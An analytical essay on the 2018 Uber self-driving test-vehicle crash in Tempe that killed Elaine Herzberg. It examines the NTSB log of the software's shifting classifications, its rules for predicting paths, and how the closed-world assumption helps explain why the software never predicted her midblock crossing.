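# The 2018 Uber Crash in Tempe and the Assumptions Built into Its Driving Software

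## The crash, the test vehicle and the closed-world assumption

On the night of Sunday, 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The vehicle, a production Volvo, belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) of the ride-hailing company Uber. ATG had fitted it with its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that did the driving, and employed a vehicle operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings twenty months later as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated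 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The ADS reported no sensor fault. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The ADS tracked her until the vehicle hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Explaining the crash therefore requires looking beyond the sensors to what the software could do with their data, and to the people who were supposed to compensate for its limits.

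### The road

The collision happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road with a posted limit of 45 mph. Police found that five of the six streetlights within about 600 feet of the spot were working. Herzberg becomes visible in the footage from the vehicle's forward cameras only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

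The northbound roadway there is 51 feet wide. From right to left, it has a 4-foot bicycle lane, two 13.6-foot through lanes, and two turn lanes, which the road widens to fit. A landscaped median about 71 feet wide separates it from the southbound side. Herzberg was walking east from the median with the bicycle at her left side, so the Volvo, in the right-hand through lane, approached from her right. Based on those widths, she had to cross about 33 feet of open roadway to reach the Volvo's lane, and nothing blocked the line of sight between her and the vehicle.

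The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, at Curry Road, and the next one 2,700 feet to the south. Arizona law required her to yield to vehicles, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The median also had an X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Few people walked along this stretch. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours, and a nearby musical event probably raised that number. Northbound traffic averaged 16,800 vehicles a day.

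### The test vehicle and its route

The Volvo was a 2017 XC90 SUV. ATG had replaced the third row of seats with computers and mounted sensors around the body. One lidar, a device that measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses, sat on the roof and scanned 360 degrees to a range of more than 100 metres. Eight radars, which do the same with radio waves, covered all sides by alternating between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65. There were also eleven cameras. (NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports in the docket, the public file behind the final report, gives the total as ten but lists eleven.) Darkness hindered only the cameras, because lidar and radar supply their own illumination.

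Operators could switch on the ADS only along routes that ATG had mapped. To make each detailed map, ATG's staff first drove the route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, signals, signs, gradients and buildings. On later trips, the ADS located the vehicle by matching sensor data to the map. An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads and conditions it is designed for. In Tempe, the ODD covered urban and rural roads, but not highways, at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in any weather except heavy rain or snow.

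The crash happened within the ODD in every respect. The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, the ADS had been in control for about 19 minutes, and one vehicle operator was aboard. But a map of this kind covers only things that don't move, so the software handled moving objects through a series of processing steps that it repeated continually as it drove.

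### From detection to braking

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI in physical machines, divides the software of a self-driving car into perception, prediction, planning and control. ATG's ADS had the same basic structure. Suppose the car is traveling at 40 mph and a cyclist is riding at 10 mph in the same lane, 200 feet ahead.

In the detection stage, the sensors register something solid at a certain place on the road. Tracking links this detection to the ones before and after it, and the series of positions gives a heading and a speed, here 10 mph in the car's own direction. Classification then labels the object. ATG's software had the classes vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other" for objects it could not identify. Finally, path prediction estimates where the object will go. It used the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history,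 and a goal, which was the destination or direction the software assumed for an object of that class in that place. For a bicycle in a travel lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane with the traffic.

Planning compares the cyclist's predicted path with the car's. In the example, the car gains on the cyclist at 30 mph and would reach the bicycle in about four and a half seconds, so the planner slows the car or moves it over. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. If path prediction had treated the cyclist as stationary, the planner would have calculated a collision in 3.4 seconds and braked harder than necessary. If path prediction had wrongly predicted that the cyclist would turn into a driveway, the planner might not have braked.

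The planner uses only current positions and predicted paths, so a wrong prediction can keep the car from braking. The planner won't brake for someone in the next lane until the software predicts a path from there into the car's lane. According to NTSB investigators, ATG designed the vehicle to change its plan or begin avoiding a hazard when a predicted path crossed its own. The car's response therefore depends heavily on which paths the software can produce.

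### The closed-world assumption

Travellers who find no 9:15 train on a station timetable conclude that none runs, because they assume the railway has listed every train. They would be wrong to conclude the same from a friend's note of the trains she usually catches. Nobody expects that note to be complete, so the 9:15 could run every day without being on it.

The traveller's inference became a formal rule for databases with Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a workshop paper that Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, published as a book chapter in 1978. Take a database DB and any elementary statement P(c), for instance that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. If DB does not prove P(c), the closed-world assumption adds the denial, ¬P(c). The answer to a question is then whatever follows from the enlarged set

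DB ∪ { ¬P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }.

Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the database neither proves nor refutes stays unknown. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database records that a teaches students A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. A query for the teachers who do not teach B returns no names under the open-world assumption, because the database holds no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption it returns c and d, which is the answer almost anyone would give.

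The closed-world rule is very convenient because the false statements about any subject far outnumber the true ones, and no airline could list every pair of cities it does not connect. But the rule assumes complete knowledge. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* considers a flight schedule whose users do not know whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. If the schedule omits the flight, the rule leads them to conclude that it does not exist.

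The rule can also go wrong when the database contains no error. For example, a database might contain only the statement that a train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2. Neither alternative can be proved from it, so the rule denies both, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a large and useful class of databases, but those databases exclude open alternatives of this sort. A shape on a dark road presents such an alternative when it must be either a bicycle or a pedestrian and the evidence doesn't yet show which.

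### From databases to traffic

A self-driving car's list is its environment model, the system's description of what else is in the world and how it can behave. The model covers certain kinds of road user and certain ways for each to move. If it does not provide for a pedestrian crossing at some point, the software generates no crossing path, and the planner proceeds as if nobody could cross there. A database, by comparison, tries to prove a statement and treats it as false if the proof fails. The driving software attempts no such proof, but the effect on the road is much the same, so the term "closed-world assumption" applies to it in a looser sense. Public roads are an open world, a setting in which things may exist or happen that the model does not list.

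Machine learning researchers mostly apply the idea of a closed world to classes of object. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a "closed set assumption", under which no classes exist beyond those fixed in advance, so a model trained on cats and dogs works as if there were no other animals. According to *VOLA* (2026), driving software with a fixed set of labels has no reliable output for an object outside the set. *VLA-R* (2025) makes the same criticism of most systems that turn sensor data into driving actions without separate stages.

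Herzberg's case does not fit that pattern well. ATG's software had a class for pedestrians and a class called "other" for whatever it could not identify. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even people it did classify that way had no goal assigned to them when they were away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of research on predicting how road users move, offers a closer parallel. Its examples of the limits of closed-world assumptions begin with animal-drawn carts, but they also include familiar road users doing things the model does not account for, such as construction vehicles driving against the traffic and police officers overriding the usual rules by hand.

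The NTSB did not use the term "closed-world", so the label is an interpretation of its findings. Because every model leaves something out, calling a crash a closed-world failure explains little without identifying which omission mattered and how it led to the collision. The label also does not distinguish omissions caused by ignorance from those made knowingly. A railway timetable misleads travellers whether its compiler had never heard of a missing train or knew about it and left it out. According to a rival account of the Tempe crash, ATG was like the second compiler, in that it knew people cross midblock, away from crosswalks, but managed the hazard badly.

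### The official cause and the sources of evidence

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road and supervise the ADS because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It also found that three failings at ATG contributed to the crash. These were an inadequate safety risk assessment, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three to ATG's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that the Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of testing was insufficient.

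Much of the evidence behind these findings came from companies with a stake in them. ATG supplied the vehicle's log, which NTSB investigators used with a playback of the sensor data to build a timeline. Volvo's factory recorders held overlapping data on the vehicle's motion, and the two sets agreed. No second recorder existed for the software's classifications and predicted paths. NTSB investigator Ensar Becic produced the description of the software's design, in a group whose other members were Noah Zych of ATG and Jan Ivarsson of Volvo.

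Volvo simulated how its factory safety systems would have handled the situation, and ATG did the same with software it had revised after the crash. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom re-created the collision on a closed course with a motorised dummy. NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, for which Zych was again a group member, covers ATG's policies, training and safety culture. Investigators also interviewed vehicle operators. Evidence from outside the investigation comes from theoretical work on what a mathematical proof about driving software can guarantee, and from studies of driving systems built since the crash.

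## What the vehicle's log recorded in the last six seconds

NTSB investigators used data from ATG to compile a table of the moments when the ADS changed how it classified Herzberg or the path it predicted for her. All of its rows appear below. "Static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. The last column gives the result of the software's check for a conflict with the Volvo's path.

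| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class (sensor) | Predicted path | On the Volvo's path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | – |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | – | – | – |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Travelling in the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between static and travelling in the left through lane | No |
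| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Travelling in the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the Volvo's lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the Volvo's lane | Fully |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | – |

The rows without a classification concern only the car and the vehicle operator. At 9.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo began to speed up from 35 mph because the speed limit had risen, and by 5.8 seconds before impact it was going 44 mph. The operator disengaged the ADS by taking hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

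The Volvo slowed during the last 2.5 seconds before the impact because its route turned right at Curry Road, the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg. At 3.6 seconds before the impact, the ADS had generated a plan to slow down for the turn. It planned only one slowdown because of Herzberg, and it did so 0.2 seconds before the impact. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether that slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

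### From the first detection to the left through lane

Radar detected Herzberg first, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 10 feet from the median curb, in the middle of the strip where the two turn lanes begin to form, and the Volvo was about 350 feet away. The ADS classified her as a vehicle and estimated her speed, but it predicted no path for her and found no conflict. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at about 325 feet. The delay may be due to range, since 325 feet was close to the lidar's limit and the radar reached much farther.

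The ADS treated the lidar's detection as a new object and classified it as "other". A new object has no tracking history, so the software had no earlier positions from which to calculate a velocity, even though the radar had estimated a speed moments before. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. For a full second, the software therefore treated a woman walking toward the through lanes as a stationary object in a turn lane, well clear of the Volvo.

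At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified the object as a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions it had already recorded for that object. It therefore still predicted that the object would stay where it was, even though it normally assumed that a vehicle in a lane would drive along that lane.

Three tenths of a second later, the software still classified the object as a vehicle and had a short tracking history for it. It used this history and the usual goal for a vehicle to predict that the object would travel in the left through lane, next to the Volvo's. Herzberg had just entered that lane and was crossing it at nearly a right angle. The Volvo was 243 feet from the point of impact. The prediction would have been reasonable for a car driving north, and in that case the Volvo could have safely stayed in its own lane.

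### From vehicle to bicycle

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software switched its classification several times between vehicle and other. After each switch, it went back to predicting that the object was static. When the classification stayed the same, it again predicted travel in the left through lane. Neither prediction put the object in the Volvo's path. The NTSB gives no specific reason for the switching, noting only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

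Every classification in the table came from radar or lidar, although ATG had designed the ADS to combine radar, lidar and camera data. The system favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. Darkness may have limited what the cameras could add, since their footage shows Herzberg only in about the last two seconds.

At 2.6 seconds the ADS classified the object as a bicycle. This was partly right, since Herzberg was pushing one, but changing the class again reset the object's history and produced another static prediction. A tenth of a second later the software had some history to use and predicted that the bicycle would travel in the left through lane, like a cyclist riding north with the traffic. Each entry in the table holds until the next one, so this prediction stood for a full second, during which the Volvo covered about 65 feet.

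At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again classified the object as "other" and predicted that it would remain static. The object was partly in the Volvo's lane, and the software registered an overlap with the Volvo's path for the first time. It generated a plan to pass to the right of the object. That could have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from the Volvo's left to right, so the plan led through the space she was about to enter. The plan remained valid for two more data points, which suggests that the readings came every tenth of a second.

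At 1.2 seconds, the software again classified the object as a bicycle. It immediately assigned the object a goal, without any tracking history, and predicted a path in the Volvo's lane. The Volvo could no longer steer around it. The ADS registered an emergency and began action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back braking. When that period ended, at 0.2 seconds, the classification and predicted path were unchanged, and the ADS sounded an alert.

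Although the software detected the conflict 1.2 seconds before impact, it still had not predicted that anyone would cross the road. It usually assumed that a bicycle in a travel lane would ride along that lane, and Herzberg had reached the Volvo's lane. None of the predicted paths in the table crosses the road.

### A straight-line estimate

A rough calculation shows what the software could have predicted by assuming only that the object would keep moving as it had been. The bicycle lane and the two through lanes take up 31.2 feet of the 51-foot roadway, so the left through lane begins 19.8 feet from the median curb. Herzberg was about 10 feet from that curb at 5.6 seconds and had just entered the lane at 3.9 seconds. She had therefore walked about 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds:

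9.8 feet ÷ 1.7 seconds = a little over 5.7 feet per second, or just under 4 mph.

At that speed she would walk about 22 more feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds, which would put her about 42 feet from the median curb at the moment of impact. The Volvo's lane runs from 33.4 to 47 feet from that curb, so her projected straight path ends inside the lane, roughly 9 feet from its left edge.

Physical evidence from the scene is consistent with this. The Tempe police measured the point of impact at 8.14 feet into the lane, according to Green's human-factors review of the crash, *Death By Uber 1*. Both figures lie to the right of the lane's centre. NTSB's 2018 *Preliminary Report* also states that the right front side of the Volvo struck Herzberg. The line fits the log too, because it has her crossing into the Volvo's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the software first registered an overlap.

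The two starting positions are approximate, but the result doesn't depend on exact values. From the edge of the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, any steady speed between about 3.5 and 7 feet per second would put her in the Volvo's lane at impact. Her speed would still fall within that range if the 9.8 feet she had walked by the 3.9-second mark were off by 2 feet in either direction.

In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green calculates that Elaine Herzberg walked at 6.32 feet per second, assuming that she was 35.4 feet from the point of impact when the automated driving system detected her. The NTSB's starting position and the police measurement give a distance of about 31.5 feet and an average speed of 5.6 feet per second. Green uses the faster speed to place her at the edge of the left through lane 3.4 seconds before the impact, half a second later than the NTSB does. If she had walked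 at Green's speed from the NTSB's position at 3.9 seconds, she would still have been in the Volvo's lane at impact.

The calculation so far uses the actual time of impact, which the software did not have 3.9 seconds beforehand. It did have the Volvo's speed and the distance to the object. At 44.8 mph, the Volvo would cover the 243 feet to the point of impact in about 3.7 seconds, by which time the straight line puts Herzberg about 41 feet from the median curb, again in the Volvo's lane. A forecast made at 3.9 seconds could therefore have shown a conflict 2.7 seconds before the ADS registered the emergency, when the Volvo was only about 70 feet from the point of impact.

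By this estimate, Herzberg seems to have kept close to the same pace and direction from the first detection to the impact, so her earlier movement was a good guide to where she would go. This does not mean that a driving system should extend every pedestrian's path in a straight line. Many people walk up to the edge of a lane and stop to let a car pass, and a car that braked for all of them would brake constantly.

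### The history resets and the assumed goal

The software made little use of that movement, partly because of the history resets. Their direct effect is clearest at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, when the object had just entered a class that came with a goal and the software predicted a static path only until it had some history again. These delays lasted 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, respectively. The switching between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds added more delay, but the table does not give the length of each interval.

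At 5.2 and 1.5 seconds, by contrast, the software classified the object as "other". A separate rule treated such objects as static, so keeping the tracking history might not have changed the prediction. The missing history still mattered most at 1.5 seconds. The lidar had followed the "bicycle" for more than a second, during which Herzberg walked about 6 feet toward the Volvo's lane. If the software had used those positions, it could have detected that the gap to the right of the object was closing.

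Even when the software used Herzberg's tracking history to predict her path, the resets left it with very little. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had tracked her for a second, but the software discarded that record when it reclassified her. At 3.9 seconds it had at most 0.3 seconds of history, in which she had moved less than 2 feet. At 2.5 seconds it had a tenth of a second, in which she had moved about half a foot.

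The resets alone do not explain the failure, because the prediction was also wrong at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software was using the tracking history. Herzberg was moving across the lane, but the software assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle had the goal of traveling along it, and it based her predicted path on that goal.

The reset explanation is plausible for the reading at 2.5 seconds, because half a foot of movement may be too little to reveal a direction, which would have left the software with only the goal to go on. It is less plausible for the second that followed. The class stayed the same until 1.5 seconds, the available history grew to about a second, and Herzberg walked from the middle of the left through lane to the edge of the Volvo's lane. The table records no change in the predicted path during that time.

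An unbroken history starting 5.2 seconds before impact might have outweighed the assumed goal. This can't be determined from the log, because the software never had much more than a second of history at once. The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to a combination of causes: the ADS never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it dropped her tracking history when her class changed, and it could not assign her the goal of crossing midblock.

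Every path the software predicted had the object either staying still or travelling along a lane. On either assumption, an object outside the Volvo's lane would never enter it, so the software could find a conflict only once Herzberg was already in the lane, about a second and a half before the impact. The log comes closest here to supporting the closed-world label, because the predictions left out movement across lanes, which is what she was doing.

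### The limits of the log

ATG was the only source for the classes and predicted paths. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls what the company provided a "data summary of relevant events", while the final report refers to a comprehensive dataset covering the vehicle's whole 39 minutes on public roads.

Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's motion but did not show how the ADS classified Herzberg. One factory module normally recorded the activity of Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems, which could detect pedestrians, but it held no such data for this trip because those systems were off whenever the ADS was driving.

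The logged speeds and times are roughly consistent with the NTSB's distances. Multiplying the speeds by the intervals between rows gives about 249 feet from 3.9 seconds before impact, compared with the NTSB's 243, and about 360 feet from the first detection, compared with 350. This supports the times and distances, but it doesn't test whether the object classes in the log are correct.

Uber has also been accused of being an unreliable source. Kratter and Morrison's *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* describes a recorded call between a Tempe detective and an Uber technical program manager, in which the manager reportedly warned that the company would not be fully open with the police or the NTSB if openness was against its interests. Kratter and Morrison had reason to discredit Uber because they were defending the vehicle operator against a charge of negligent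 homicide. Yet their motion does not identify any false entry in the log, and it goes through the rows one by one to argue that the software was defective.

The log's content also makes tampering in Uber's favour less likely. It shows that the software tracked a woman for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian, a failure that a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to invent. It is harder to rule out that Uber selectively omitted data. According to Kratter and Morrison, the manager had already taken his concerns to the NTSB, so its investigators probably knew of them when they examined the data.

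The official account changed somewhat during the investigation. The NTSB at first placed the earliest radar and lidar observations about 6 seconds before the impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds. It gave the order of classes as unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. The text of the later *Vehicle Automation Report* gives "other" as the first class, but its table begins with a vehicle detected by radar. The text and table are consistent if the text counts only the lidar's classifications.

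The table's omissions are a more serious limitation. It lists only changes, and it compresses the switching between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds into a single row. At ten readings a second, that row covers about a dozen readings, but the table doesn't show how many were "vehicle" and how many were "other". It also omits the velocities that the software estimated for Herzberg, so readers can't check whether the software measured her sideways movement correctly and then overrode it, or never measured it properly.

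The NTSB warns that path prediction was complex and used many factors not shown in the table. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had just classified the object as a bicycle, with no tracking history, and predicted that it would stay still. At 1.2 seconds the circumstances were the same, yet the software immediately assigned the object a goal and predicted a path in the Volvo's lane. A factor outside the table must explain the difference, perhaps the object's position.

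The software generated several possible paths for each object, but the table gives only the one the NTSB reported at each moment, without probabilities. The software may have produced other paths for Herzberg and given them less weight, so the table cannot show all the movements the software could predict.

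## Which road users and movements the software could represent

The vehicle's log records what the software predicted for one person on one night. The software's range of possible predictions depended on its rules for turning a detected object into a path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and its later final report both describe these rules, with a few important differences in wording. Neither description includes code or numerical thresholds, so they outline the design but leave some details open.

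### From a class to a predicted path

ATG's software assigned each object to only one of four classes at a time. This assumes that every road user fits a single class, and that the software's best guess at that class is good enough to act on. Classifiers usually score every class before picking one, and ATG's may have done so too, but the NTSB does not describe any way for a second-best guess to affect the predicted path.

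The software assigned each object a goal based on its class and location. According to the NTSB's final report, the goal of a vehicle in a travel lane was "generally" to travel with the traffic, a wording that allows for cars that turn or change lanes. The software relied on a map of speed limits and permissible lanes, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, and the goals seem to have followed features of this kind, with lanes for vehicles and bicycles and crosswalks for pedestrians. This assumes that people use a road as it was designed to be used. The assumption is useful because a car's lane is often a better guide to where the car will be in three seconds than a noisy measurement of its heading.

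The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, so resetting the history when the label changed removed one of the two inputs. This amounted to assuming that a relabelled object was a new one with an unknown past. But the lidar had measured the earlier positions without needing to know what the object was, so they were still correct after a vehicle was relabelled as a bicycle. The NTSB gives no reason for the reset. Perhaps ATG used a separate motion model for each class, and positions processed as a car's would not have fitted easily into the bicycle model, but this is a guess.

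The software treated "other" objects as static, which assumes that things it cannot identify do not move. It therefore did not count such an object as a possible obstacle unless the object was directly in the Volvo's path.

The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it did not automatically treat them as static. It could predict a path from their observed velocity as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls this path only a "trajectory", while the final report specifies that it might be a midblock crossing. The software therefore assumed that people set out to cross only at crosswalks, and elsewhere it had to observe them moving before it could predict a crossing.

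### The route to a midblock crossing

The table below combines these rules. Each cell gives the motion the software would predict for an object not already in the Volvo's path, according to the NTSB's description.

| Class and place | History in use | History just reset |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a travel lane | Along the lane, adjusted to its earlier positions | Along the lane |
| Bicycle in a travel lane | Along the lane, adjusted to its earlier positions | Along the lane |
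| "Other" | Static | Static |
| Pedestrian near a crosswalk | Probably across at the crosswalk | Probably across at the crosswalk |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Wherever the observed velocity points, possibly across the road | Probably static |

Three of the ten cells are inferences. The NTSB does not state what goal the software assigned to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, though crossing there is the most likely one. It also does not state how the software treated a newly labelled pedestrian away from a crosswalk, who had neither a goal nor a tracking history from which to predict a path.

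Only the cell for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, with history in use, clearly allows a midblock crossing. The cells for vehicles and bicycles with a history are less certain. The software used earlier positions to help predict their paths, so enough sideways movement might have produced a path out of the lane. The log shows no sign of such a path, even between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, when the object classified as a bicycle had up to a second of history.

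The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Based on the sum of the intervals in the log, it classified her as a bicycle for about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds before impact, as "other" for 1.3 seconds and as a vehicle for 0.8 seconds. For the remaining 1.2 seconds it switched between vehicle and "other".

Most of the logged predictions match the table. The software predicted a static path whenever it classified the object as "other", and a path along the lane once a vehicle or bicycle had some history. The exceptions are vehicles and bicycles whose history it had just reset. Under the rule, their goal alone should have led the software to predict a path along the lane, but when it first classified the object detected by lidar as a vehicle, 4.2 seconds before impact, it predicted a static path. Herzberg's position might explain this. The straight-line estimate from the log puts her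 about 2 feet short of the left through lane at that moment, on the strip where the turn lanes begin, and ATG's map may not have marked a travel lane there.

Her position does less to explain why the software predicted a static path for the newly labelled bicycle at 2.6 seconds but immediately assigned it a goal at 1.2 seconds, because she was in a through lane both times.

The wording of the rule changed between the two documents. The *Vehicle Automation Report* states that a newly labelled bicycle in a travel lane "is assigned" the goal of moving with the traffic, which contradicts the entry at 2.6 seconds. The final report states that it "could be assigned" that goal, which is compatible with both entries but no longer specifies when the software would assign it. One of the factors missing from the log may have been that the software had already classified the object as a bicycle 0.3 seconds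 earlier, if some trace of that classification survived the reset.

The discrepancy does not give the software another way to predict a crossing, since neither a static path nor one along the lane crosses the road. But it may have affected when the software detected the emergency. The software abandoned its plan to steer around Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, when it assigned her the goal. Her movement explains some of the change, but the goal probably contributed, because a cyclist riding along the Volvo's lane would stay in front of the car. If so, a wrong assumption about her direction helped the software detect the danger.

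### Unknown objects treated as stationary ones

By including a class called "other", ATG in effect acknowledged that its list of classes was incomplete. The closed-world assumption entered later, when the software had to predict how such an object would move. According to a footnote in the NTSB's final report, the system viewed "other" objects as unknown, so their direction of travel would also have been unknown.

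In Reiter's terms, let Moves(o, d) mean that object o is moving in direction d. If the software cannot identify an object, the object's class does not establish Moves(o, d) for any direction. Under the open-world assumption, every direction stays possible, and the planner has to allow for more than one. The rule for "other" instead treated Moves(o, d) as false for every d, which means that o is standing still. The software had no information about which way Herzberg was going, so it treated her as stationary.

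There are practical reasons for the rule. Many things that a car cannot identify really are stationary, such as bags, fallen branches and roadworks equipment. The lidar also kept updating the object's position, so the software always had a recent starting point. But a static prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. At Herzberg's estimated speed of a little over 5.7 feet per second, it would be wrong by nearly 6 feet after one second and by about 14 feet after two and a half, slightly more than the width of a through lane. A car travelling at 44 mph takes roughly two and a half seconds to stop under hard braking, so a pedestrian who starts a full lane away can be in front of the car by the time it could have stopped.

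When the lidar first detected Herzberg, 5.2 seconds before impact, she was about 21 feet from the Volvo's lane. Anything moving toward the lane at 3 mph could have reached it before the Volvo arrived. If the planner had allowed for the unknown object walking, it would have found a potential conflict immediately. But it would also have found potential conflicts with every bag and branch within 20 feet of the lane, and a car that slowed for all of them would be close to useless. Engineers have other ways to model unknown objects, which fall between assuming that they all stay still and assuming that any of them might walk.

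ATG's rule was stricter in one respect than Reiter's, which treats a statement as false only if the database cannot prove it. At the first lidar reading, the software had no evidence that the object was moving. A second later, Herzberg had walked nearly 6 feet and the software had that evidence, but it still predicted a static path. A cautious default would have treated an unknown object as static only until the sensors detected it moving.

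The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still use the person's observed velocity to predict their path. ATG applied this method only to objects that the software had already identified as people, although velocity is just as informative for an unidentified object.

### Whether the crossing was "unrepresentable"

The table shows that the software could predict a midblock crossing for a person it kept classifying as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes its failure to predict Herzberg's crossing to the combination of the missing pedestrian label, the history resets and the missing crossing goal. Removing these factors one at a time shows how they depended on each other.

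If ATG had added a midblock crossing goal for pedestrians and changed nothing else, the goal would never have applied to Elaine Herzberg, because none of the classes the software logged for her was "pedestrian".

If ATG had instead removed only the history resets, the software would still have predicted a static path whenever it classified the pedestrian as "other". When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it would have had both a longer history and the goal of following the lane, and it is unclear from the NTSB's description which would have determined the predicted path.

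The third possibility is that the software classified her correctly, with nothing else changed. A steady pedestrian label would have put her in the only cell that allows a crossing, and her velocity pointed straight across the road. No other single correction leads to a crossing under the stated rules, but the NTSB writes only that the software "might" have predicted one. It does not specify how long "continually" had to last or report any occasion on which the software predicted a midblock crossing.

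The label would also have had to stay the same. If the software had alternated between pedestrian and bicycle, as it did between vehicle and "other", each change would have removed the history again and left the software with no basis for predicting a pedestrian's path. The missing goal mattered most here, because a crossing goal would have let the software predict that she would cross as soon as it labelled her a pedestrian, without waiting for a new history.

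"Unrepresentable" is therefore accurate for an object that the software classed as "other", because the software could not assign it any movement. The word is too strong for a midblock crossing, which the software could represent, but only if it recognised the person as a pedestrian and continued to do so. It never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

### A person walking a bicycle

Herzberg was hard to classify correctly, partly because she had features of two of the classes. A person pushing a bicycle has the wheels and frame of a cyclist but moves like a pedestrian. Seen from the Volvo, she was in front of the bicycle, with its wheels extending ahead of her and behind. Forward-camera video shows that she and the bicycle were at right angles to the Volvo when it hit them. A sensor facing them would have detected a person and a bicycle together, in a shape similar to that of a cyclist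 riding across the road.

A human driver can describe a person pushing a bicycle without choosing between "pedestrian" and "bicycle." ATG's software had to choose one, and it used that label to predict where the object would go. "Bicycle" was a defensible description of what the object looked like, but in a travel lane it also led the software to predict that the object would move with the traffic. Nothing about Herzberg's slow walk across the lane suggested that.

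The software had a small number of possible descriptions for Elaine Herzberg, but it settled on one at a time and switched between them, so it lost the information that at least one of them was true. If it had kept "pedestrian" as a second possibility, even an unlikely one, it could have considered a path across the lane as well as a path along it. The planner could then have weighed the small chance of a crossing against the severity of hitting someone.

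The gap in the design affected cyclists who stayed on their bicycles as well as people on foot. Someone riding straight across a road midblock is clearly a cyclist, but under the bicycle rule the software would by default have expected that person to turn and follow the lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software as failing to predict Herzberg's goal either as a pedestrian crossing midblock or as a cyclist.

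### The dispute over crosswalks and classification

This analysis assumes that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Some evidence suggests that it could not. If so, the software could not have used the one cell that allows a midblock crossing, and such a crossing would indeed be "unrepresentable."

The NTSB released the docket on 5 November 2019, two weeks before it adopted the final report. In a single sentence, the *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes both the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian and the failure to predict her goal to the lack of a crosswalk where she was crossing. Read literally, this means that the pedestrian classification depended on a crosswalk. The sentence may instead have been meant to explain only the missing goal, with the classification failure included in the same clause for brevity.

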